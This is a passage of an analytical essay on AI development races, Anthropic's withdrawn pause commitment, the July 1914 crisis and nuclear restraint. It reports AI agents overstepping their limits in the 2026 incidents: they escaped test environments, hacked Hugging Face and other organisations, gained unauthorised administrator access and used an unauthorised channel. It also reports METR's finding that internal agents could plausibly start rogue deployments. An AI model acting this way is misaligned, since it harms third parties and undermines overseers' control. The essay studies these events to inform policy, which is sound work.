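In the middle row, both players would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would then get 0. But a player who expects the rival to deploy loses 13 by deploying and 20 by holding back. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the loss from ruin is 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even threshold rises to about 251 while the preemption threshold stays at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of values at which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

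In the inequality for the argument from self-interest, this is the case where *q*, the chance of ruin after holding back, equals *p*, the chance after deploying. Tan contrasts this case with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so *D* still deters it from striking.

The cancellation depends on a strong assumption that the rival would deploy an equally risky system at the same moment. This is why the follower's payoff uses the same *π* as the leader's. But in Tan's model, *π* rises as researchers spend more time on safety. Suppose a player who holds back can expect the rival to deploy only after further research has raised the chance of safety from 80% to 90%. The expected loss from following then falls from 20 to 10, and the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 13.75. *D* matters again, so Premise 4 can hold even when the rival is certain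 to deploy, as long as holding back makes that rival slower or more careful.

This could easily happen, because a developer who no longer fears losing has less reason to rush. Tan similarly allows that if monitoring confirms to a leading player that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can go back to asking whether deployment is worthwhile at all. But he also warns that near the end of the race, monitoring could show a trailing player that its rival is nearly ready, and the trailing player might then deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat.

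### When each side thinks it is the safer builder

A company that believes it is the most careful is under more pressure to deploy. If a player believes its own system is safe with probability *π*₁ and the rival's with probability *π*₂, leading is worth an extra *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With ruin at 100 and the cost of deploying at 1, a player that thinks its system is one percentage point safer has a premium equal to the whole cost, so it would lead even if the system had hardly any value. At five percentage points the premium is 5, and the player would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying first.

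Here *q* is greater than *p*, so the argument from self-interest now favours deploying. The worse the player thinks ruin would be, the more reason it has to deploy. Tan attributes versions of this reasoning to Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has justified his company's place in the race partly by the failings of others.

The premium can also be negative. If a player put its own system at 75% and its rival's at 80%, its preemption threshold would be 8, so it would often do best to let the rival go first.

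Tan also expects small disasters to have little effect on the race, because the players would mainly learn that *D* is larger than they had thought. This seems too simple, since an accident would probably also lower everyone's estimate of *π*. But if *π* fell from 80% to 40%, the preemption threshold would rise only from 1.25 to 2.5, so his conclusion still holds on these numbers.

Tan thinks that changing the payoffs would do more. If the winner had to share the gains, being second would be less frightening. In the example, the follower's share would have to reach about 49% before the players waited as long as a planner who cared about both of them would want. A regulator could also require the leader to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice *D*, which he admits nobody could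 pay if *D* were the cost of global ruin. But in his formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the leader lost it for any uncertified deployment, as his description implies, a deposit of 40 would be enough in the example instead of 200, though that is still forty times the cost of deploying.

### A pause that both states would keep

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between racing and pausing. A state that pauses works more slowly but builds a completely safe system, while a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 0 when the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states.

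Two equal states each win half the time if they make the same choice. How much racing helps depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about the technology. With *σ* at 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)), or about 82% of the time. One state's payoffs, with the overall chance of catastrophe in brackets, are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.5 (0%) | 0.1824 − 0.1226*C* (12.3%) |
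| This state races | 0.695 − 0.1226*C* (12.3%) | 0.425 − 0.15*C* (15%) |

If the rival pauses, racing raises the chance of winning but creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe, so pausing is better when *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing gives up most of the chance of winning and lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, so pausing is better only when *C* is above about 8.9.

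The general formulas for these two thresholds also make it possible to change the assumptions. Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner's system is safe (0.85 here), *W* the size of the winner's advantage (1 when the winner takes everything), *P* the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. Then:

Pause if the rival pauses: *C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

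Pause even if the rival races: *C* ≥ (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

For equal states, *P* is 0.5 and *B* is 1.5. The formulas give 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59 and 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86. An intermediate line in the published derivation has a sign error, but the final formulas are correct.

If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race, although both would do better if neither did. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause, whatever each expects the other to do. Between these values, each state wants to do what the other does, so a joint pause and a race are both stable once they exist.

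| Assumptions, for equal states | Racing is the only stable outcome | Both race or both pause | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| More uncertainty, *σ* = 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, *W* = 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Uncertainty helps because it makes racing a less reliable way to win. A smaller advantage for the winner makes losing less frightening, much like Tan's shared prize.

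In the middle range, each state needs some confidence that the other will pause, but perhaps less than one might expect, and the worse a catastrophe would be, the less confidence it needs. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will pause. That threshold falls to 48% if the ratio is three to one, and to 20% if it is five to one.

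Fearon thinks that two states whose only problem was coordination could solve it by talking. That is plausible if each knows how much the other fears a catastrophe. If they don't know, private information is a problem again. Even a state that secretly intends to race gains when its rival pauses, so any state's assurances are as unconvincing as Russia's warnings were in July 1914. Inspections or other proof that is hard to fake would be much more convincing.

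A clear lead changes the outcome. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and the other assumptions are those in the first row of the table. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leading state pauses while the trailing state races, and above 3.6 both pause. The leading state does not need to trust its rival, because above 1.4 it prefers to pause whatever its rival does. If only the rival races, the leading state still has a 62% chance of winning.

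Roussel and colleagues further favor pausing by assuming that it only delays superintelligence. In their model, one of the states eventually builds a safe version, and each is equally likely to do so. If pausing meant giving up superintelligence for good, and this were worth 0, a joint pause would be stable only above the threshold of about 5.7 from the simpler inequality, not 1.6. They also assume that the race ends with the first success. In practice, the loser might go on to build its own dangerous system, in which case a pause by one state would remove less of the risk.

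They argue that states are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. Their evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, a declaration on the risks of advanced AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether governments think a catastrophe would be one, five or fifty times as bad as a safe win would be good. Anthropic was less hopeful about the trend in February 2026, when it complained that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

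### What one side's restraint can change

The two models differ mostly in *q*. Tan assumes that a player who holds back faces the same danger as one who deploys. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses lowers the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 percentage points if its rival is also pausing, but by only 2.7 points if its rival is racing. Their model therefore comes close to Tan's result when the rival is racing.

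The two results agree completely as *σ* approaches zero, where the faster of two equal states always wins. A state that pauses while its rival races then leaves the chance of catastrophe at 15%, the same as if it had raced too, and no value of *C* is high enough to make it pause. But a joint pause would still be stable if *C* were above about 2.3. Tan's cancellation is a good reason to doubt that a state will pause alone, but it does not rule out an agreement to pause together.

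Older models also make the danger depend partly on each player's own choices. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams that could each go faster by taking less care. The chance of catastrophe depended on how careful the winning team had been, so a team's caution made the world safer if that team still won. They found that adding teams increased the danger, and that giving teams more information about one another's progress could also increase it. However, their model assumed that a catastrophe was no worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues remove this limit, so a large enough catastrophe can deter the states in their model.

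Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, at the American research organisation RAND, begin with a prisoner's dilemma between two developers. They find that cooperation on safe development can become stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says their result differs from his because their players are deciding whether to start a race, while his are already in one and assume the rival is accelerating.

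If that is right, the models support different policies for different situations and do not contradict each other. A government that thinks its rival has not yet decided can lower the risk by pausing or offering to pause, but one that thinks its rival has already decided will see less point in either. Governments may easily believe that a rival has decided when it has not.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

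In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic made a promise that did not depend on its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

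Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise and describes the reason as a collective action problem. The total risk depends on many developers, and if one of them paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers would also lose the ability to do safety research. On this argument, *q* could be higher than *p*, as it is for a player with a saviour premium. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

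In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons, some of which have little to do with competitors. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Anthropic also thought that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models. A RAND report had concluded that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

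These difficulties are real, but they do not all support the same conclusion. If a company cannot protect a dangerous model from theft, a promise to pause might stop its work for years. That makes the promise harder to keep, but it does not make the model any less dangerous. Only the argument about competitors gives a reason to think that keeping the promise would not reduce the risk.

The new policy still contains some commitments to delay, which now depend on what other companies do:

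| Situation | What Anthropic commits itself to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay as needed to match their overall reduction of risk |
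| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments are close to the best strategies in the models. A developer with no close rival has no reason to preempt, so it can consider whether deployment is worth the risk. A developer whose rivals are all careful is in the range where each side should pause if the other does. But none of the three commitments requires a developer to delay when a close competitor goes ahead with weak safeguards, which is the situation Tan describes.

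The commitment to match careful competitors may also be hard to trigger, since it requires strong evidence about each of them. If there were four, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it would have enough evidence about all four only 41% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know which situation it is in. If every lab adopted the same wording and waited for proof from the others, they might never pause, even if all of them were willing to.

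An Anthropic executive defended the change by telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. They may be right, but people who run competing companies have an obvious interest in believing this.

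Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change led many outside observers to believe Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some to regard the safety commitments of AI labs as worthless. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* headline about the company dialling back its commitments, and calls the newspaper's explanation, competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong. The loss of trust also matters in the models, because a joint pause in the middle range depends on each side's confidence that the other will keep its word. A lab that withdraws a promise before the promise has required it to pause gives its rivals less reason for that confidence.

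Some evidence also suggests that one company's restraint can influence others. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. It put its own stronger safeguards into effect in May 2025, with a burden it considered reasonable, and says that some companies later introduced comparable filters against help with biological weapons. If its example contributed to these changes, its restraint lowered the risk from its rivals' models as well as its own. But filters and written policies demand much less of a company than stopping work on a leading model, and rivals that copied them might not have copied a pause.

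In April 2026 Anthropic revised its policy again and explained that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it (Anthropic, 2026, list of versions). Every company has that freedom, so the statement does little to help a rival predict whether Anthropic will stop. A promise to stop under stated conditions would at least have given the rival something to check.

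## Dangerous steps that nobody decides on as a whole

A promise to pause is useful only if somebody can keep it. Premise 5 of the argument from self-interest is that someone can hold back, and that deployment happens only if they decide to go ahead. For the argument to work, that person must also weigh the whole risk. But an official who approves one telegram, or an engineer who gives an AI system one new permission, may be able to prevent a disaster but never think of that decision as theirs.

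### The chain of decisions in July 1914

At lunch with Austria-Hungary's ambassador on 5 July, Kaiser Wilhelm II promised German support before speaking to his chancellor, Bethmann, who confirmed the promise the next day. Jagow, the foreign secretary, was on his honeymoon, and Moltke was at a spa. The war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, wrote to Moltke that he doubted the government in Vienna had really reached a decision, and that Moltke did not need to cut his stay short. The Kaiser talked to a few officers and officials on the afternoon of the 5th, but no formal council met to consider the promise's possible consequences. He then left for his annual cruise off Norway.

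Germany left the terms to Austria-Hungary, whose ministers wrote an ultimatum that they expected Serbia to reject. German officials knew its main points in advance but received the full text only on 22 July, the day before Austria-Hungary delivered it. Germany had therefore agreed to risk a war before it had read the demands, and Austria-Hungary made them assuming that Germany would deal with Russia.

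The Kaiser read Serbia's answer on the morning of 28 July and wrote that it removed every reason for war. He proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and halt there until Serbia had kept its promises. Bethmann passed on this "Halt in Belgrade" proposal that evening, after Austria-Hungary had declared war. He left out the Kaiser's opinion that there was no longer a reason to fight, and told the German ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back.

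During the night of 29–30 July, after a British warning, Bethmann finally pressed Vienna to accept. Later on 30 July, Moltke urged Vienna to mobilise against Russia at once. According to Conrad's memoirs, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister asked who was in charge in Berlin, Moltke or Bethmann. Conrad may have improved the remark afterwards, but the two men did give Vienna opposite advice.

The generals' timetables then limited the politicians' choices. Since 1913 Germany had kept only one plan for a great war, which began with an attack in the west. The plan required the army to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising, and Bethmann seems to have learned of this only on 31 July, the day before Germany mobilised. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and told Moltke to send the whole army east, but Moltke answered that this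 was impossible.

The timetables did not take away leaders' power to stop, although the historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result a "war by timetable". The Kaiser halted the advance into Luxembourg for several hours that same evening. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled Russia's general mobilisation on 29 July, and his foreign minister had to talk him into ordering it again the next day. In the exchange that Jervis and colleagues published, Trachtenberg is astonished by how little the continental powers considered what a settlement might look like. He also explains that they took dangerous steps while they might still have been negotiating because fear of war was the main thing that could make the other side compromise, so each government had a reason to let the danger grow.

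Someone who weighs the risks carefully may reject such a chain of steps at the start but approve the last one. In the earlier worked example, ruin meant a loss of 100 and success a gain of 10. Suppose that going ahead takes five steps, that each adds four percentage points to the chance of ruin and cannot be undone, and that the gain comes only after the fifth. Someone who considers the whole plan at the start compares an expected loss of 20 with an expected gain of 8, and stops. By the fifth step, only the last four points of risk can still be avoided, so the comparison is 4 against 8 and going ahead is the better choice. A careful person would have stopped at any of the first three steps.

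Jervis writes that when he teaches the prisoner's dilemma, a student occasionally asks, "Who put the people in this situation?" Germany's leaders did much to create the situation of July 1914 through the promise of 5–6 July, which they made in two days and mostly before their holidays.

### Clark's sleepwalkers and Fischer's planners

In *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had wanted an Austrian war against Serbia and had deliberately risked war with Russia and France. In *War of Illusions* (1969), he traced this policy back to a meeting on 8 December 1912, at which Moltke told the Kaiser that war should come "the sooner the better" and Admiral Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months. But Bethmann was not at the meeting, and another admiral, who recorded it in his diary, thought it had achieved practically nothing.

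Trachtenberg thinks Fischer read more into his documents than they contain. Stephen Schuker, another contributor to the exchange, replies that Fischer's readings are usually convincing. He adds that soldiers in France and Russia also talked about preventive war but had little power there. He holds that only Germany's governing elite looked for an excuse to strike first.

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) describes leaders in all the main capitals as "watchful but unseeing". Each made calculated moves, but none grasped the horror their moves would produce together. Clark also shows that control of foreign policy shifted between monarchs, ministers, ambassadors and generals within each government, so foreigners could not tell whose words counted. *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson, 2014) describes a wider move away from blaming Germany alone. Williamson reports that recent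 research shows Serbia was more culpable, Austria-Hungary more desperate and Russia more assertive than earlier accounts suggested, though Germany remains central to any explanation.

If Fischer is right, premise 5 was true in Berlin, where a small group could have prevented the war but chose to risk it. In that case, the argument from self-interest failed because of what those men believed or wanted. If Clark is right, premise 5 was at best half true, because many people could have refused to take the next step but none of them was deciding whether Europe should go to war. His account also counts against premise 2, since leaders who cannot foresee the results of their steps do not believe in the danger.

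Bethmann fits neither account perfectly. He spoke of world war and falling thrones either before or soon after he gave the promise, so he is a poor example of a sleepwalker. But he left the ultimatum to Vienna, could not control Russia's answer, and did not know all of his own army's plan. He decided to run a risk, then left most of the later decisions about how large it would be to other people.

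### AI systems in use before any release

A frontier lab's most visible decision about a model is whether to release it. By then the lab's staff may have been using it for months. Different teams grant the permissions the model needs, and each may weigh the benefit of its own permission against the small risk that permission seems to add.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this kind of use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents in use inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). If this happened, the system would be in real use without anyone having decided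 to deploy it.

The main model in OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so no release review would have considered it. OpenAI ran it without many of the protections on the models its customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later test, the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems.

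### Systems that act outside the test

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that incident on 21 July. Its models had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The models were trying to find the answers to a test of hacking skills. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI had decided to run the test, but nobody there had decided to let the models act on another company's servers. This is close to what Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment.

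Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that had built it knew. Anthropic therefore had no occasion to weigh the risk of connecting a model with reduced safeguards to real targets.

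At first Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. After finding a fourth incident and studying the first three in more depth, it now thinks the models were biased towards believing that the real internet was a simulation, and were reckless in pursuing their task. One model had stopped when it realised that its target was real, but when researchers reran the episode from various points, it usually carried on. Anthropic's audits before release had not found misalignment this severe.

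None of these incidents came close to causing ruin. Anthropic found no sign of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned task, and OpenAI describes its agents as intent on passing a test. The incidents are evidence that a system can act on the world without anyone's approval, but much weaker evidence of how much damage a future system would do.

In October, the European Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the models had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

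But the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) dispute that the Act covers this. If they are right, the Act applies most clearly to the release of a model, and these models caused their damage before any release.

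### Published weights

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over later decisions about the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the copies back. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated its research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It could not have done this to copies that thousands of people had already downloaded.

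The unilateralist's curse is much worse when many people can run a dangerous model than when only five labs can. Suppose 1,000 people can run one, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it in a way that causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. With 5,000 people it is more than 99%. Fear of ruin may restrain nearly all of them, but the argument from self-interest holds only if fear restrains everyone.

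Open models also help people defend themselves. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to reconstruct the attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued from the incident that every defender should have broad access to AI. This is a serious argument for publishing models whose worst misuse defenders can contain. It is weaker for a model that could cause ruin, because defenders might succeed nearly everywhere and still not prevent it. In August 2026, OpenAI expected that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as those in its incident. For such models, publication may be the last chance anyone has to weigh the whole risk.

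### Warnings that do not reach the top

OpenAI had signs of trouble almost two months before it understood what its agents were doing. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know how significant the earlier observations were. They fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

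Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the signs. Each group saw part of the problem and dealt with that part. People can also withhold a warning because they fear the consequences of passing it on, and a dispute at OpenAI that autumn raised this possibility.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and publicly defended the decision on 9 October. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

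The researchers disagree. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also fear that how the company talked about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

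Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, including details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. If a warning has to pass through three people to reach someone who can stop a project, and each passes it on 90% of the time, it arrives 73% of the time. If fear for their jobs means each passes it on only 70% of the time, it arrives 34% of the time, and leaders may take the silence as good news.

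### Reviews, boards and outside auditors

Companies and governments do have points at which somebody is supposed to consider the whole risk. OpenAI said it would take the results of its investigation to its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee. A government could also require a licence for the most capable AI systems, like the driverless car licence that Cruise lost.

The companies also showed in 2026 that they could stop. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and delayed the release of its Astra model. Premise 5 was therefore true of both companies once their leaders knew what had happened, but not in the weeks or months before that.

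On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its procedure for the most severe alerts, and staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The same uncertainty would now be a reason to pause, provided that the monitoring system rated the alert as severe.

Outside auditors may help to connect the partial decisions. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a commitment with the White House to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as part of a self-regulatory framework. The companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that standards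 for controls and board reviews are to follow in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, so a company that missed the deadline would mainly suffer embarrassment.

An auditor who sees only finished models and written policies will miss most of what went wrong in 2026. Access to internal models, test environments and the permissions that different teams have granted could let the auditor explain their combined effect to a board. The auditor also needs employees who are free to talk. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which is investigating its four incidents, allows staff to share confidential information and gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI's employees may want the same permission in writing before they speak to an auditor, given what Korbak says about why he lost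 his job.

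## How often restraint has held, and how to estimate the chance of deployment

People study July 1914 because restraint failed, so anyone who relied on that case alone would overestimate how often restraint fails. Europe's great powers passed up several other occasions to fight in the ten years before 1914, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

The argument from self-interest puts the chance of a ruinous act close to zero. The outbreak of war in 1914 can show that this is overconfident, because one clear exception is enough for that, but it can't show on its own that the chance is high. To estimate the chance, one also has to count the times when leaders held back.

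### Four crises that ended without a great-power war

In 1905 Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco. The French premier, Maurice Rouvier, saw no chance of winning a war, so he forced out his foreign minister and accepted an international conference. In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina. Russia, Austria-Hungary and Serbia called up troops, and the crisis lasted until March 1909, when Germany threatened Russia and Russia told Serbia to give way. In 1911 French troops marched to the Moroccan city of Fez, and Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir. Britain backed France, and Germany settled for territory in the French Congo.

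The Balkan Wars of 1912–13 caused another crisis. Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia and Montenegro, and the great powers came close to war in 1912, according to *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014). Ambassadors meeting in London eventually agreed to create an independent Albania, which kept Serbia from the Adriatic coast.

1914-1918-online's *The Way to War* gives three reasons why peace held in 1909. The Russian army was still weak after its defeat by Japan, and Russia's leaders knew it. France and Britain gave Russia only token support. Austria-Hungary's foreign minister and the heir to its throne, Franz Ferdinand, did not want war, and neither did their allies in Berlin and Rome. Self-interest clearly restrained the Russians, as it had restrained Rouvier in 1905. But they were afraid of losing, and that fear restrains only the side that expects to lose. Bloch had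 counted on a different fear, that a war would ruin everybody.

By the spring of 1914 the great powers had gone through four crises without a war between them. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary case of each outcome. It would have given a one-in-six chance that the next crisis would lead to war. With July 1914 included, the figure rises to two in seven, or 29%. Someone who predicted peace in every crisis would have been right four times out of five. But at one in six per crisis, the chance that at least one of five further crises leads to war is about 60%, so a low risk in each crisis adds up to a high risk if crises keep coming.

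Each settlement changed the conditions for the next crisis, but this calculation treats the crises as separate trials of the same kind. During the first Moroccan crisis the British and French armies began secret talks, and by 1911 a British general had made detailed plans for sending troops to the continent. The Bosnian crisis ended at least fifteen years of cooperation between Austria-Hungary and Russia in the Balkans. Russia had backed down in 1909 and would have found it more humiliating to do so again, so *h*, the value of holding back in the inequality, had fallen.

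Economic ties also helped to keep the peace, but this restraint weakened too. In *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, Mulligan (2026) thinks the great powers stayed at peace for more than forty years after 1871 partly because leaders feared losing supplies and markets, and feared the financial collapse and unrest that war might cause. Britain and France could also get much of what they wanted through loans and trade. Germany was vulnerable to financial setbacks, and Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia found that economic pressure could not secure their vital interests. Between 1911 and 1914, the leaders of these four countries turned increasingly to military threats. According to Mulligan, none of them wanted a general war, but their decisions together helped to produce one.

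If he is right, self-interest did prevent wars, and for longer than most political predictions stay true. It worked best on the powers that were benefiting from peace. A frontier lab with a secure lead may be patient for the same reason, while a lab running out of money has less to lose by taking a risk.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a better test of how people behave when they expect ruin. In the 81 years since the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, nobody has used one in war, although nuclear-armed states have fought many wars and lost some.

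Deterrence probably explains much of this, but AI meets only some of the conditions that make deterrence work. Leaders had photographs of Hiroshima and measurements from hundreds of nuclear tests, so none of them could seriously doubt what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city. By contrast, leading AI developers' estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

Retaliation was also nearly certain once each side had missiles that could survive a first strike. Nobody retaliates like this against a lab that deploys dangerous AI. The harm comes from the system itself or from people who misuse it, perhaps much later, and the lab may hope to correct the fault before then. A state might threaten to sabotage a rival's project, but a government could doubt that threat more easily than one backed by a submarine full of missiles. As Tan notes, waiting was also fairly safe for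 a nuclear state, whereas a developer that waits may share the catastrophe its rival causes.

A nuclear weapon also gives a state most of its benefit without being fired, because its existence deters attack. An AI system provides no benefit until somebody uses it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts about 12,300 nuclear warheads in the world and only 436 working reactors. States have been much more careful about using nuclear weapons than about building them. The same kind of restraint would give little protection against an AI system that could do harm as soon as its developers ran it.

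Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, and Ferguson calls its self-restraint striking. The Americans later fought in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against enemies who had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this to a moral taboo in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). This is encouraging for AI, because a taboo can restrain an actor even when it has no retaliation to fear. But the nuclear taboo forbids a single clear act, exploding a weapon, whereas a lab can deploy an AI system gradually by granting it one permission at a time.

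The close calls make the nuclear record look less secure. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American ships tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By most accounts an officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, opposed using it. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system.

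Suppose each of the 21 or so documented close calls, counting Petrov's false alarm, had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through all 21 would be 0.95^21, or about 34%. The record is therefore compatible with safeguards that nearly always work, but also with moderately good luck. The length of the peace is stronger evidence against a high risk, because at 5% a year the chance of lasting 81 years would have been less than 2%. At 1% a year, it would have been 44%.

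Another bias runs in the opposite direction from the one that affects 1914. Historians can study a failure of restraint only if people survive it. People survived the First World War to write about it, but they might not have survived a full nuclear war. If a failure would kill everyone, anyone looking back will find that restraint has held so far, even if the risk was high. A record of success is therefore weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than about the risk of smaller disasters.

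### Restraint by AI developers in 2026

Some AI developers have also held back, for a time or in part. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The model had discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure, and had linked several flaws in the Linux kernel so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave more than 50 large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model and $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

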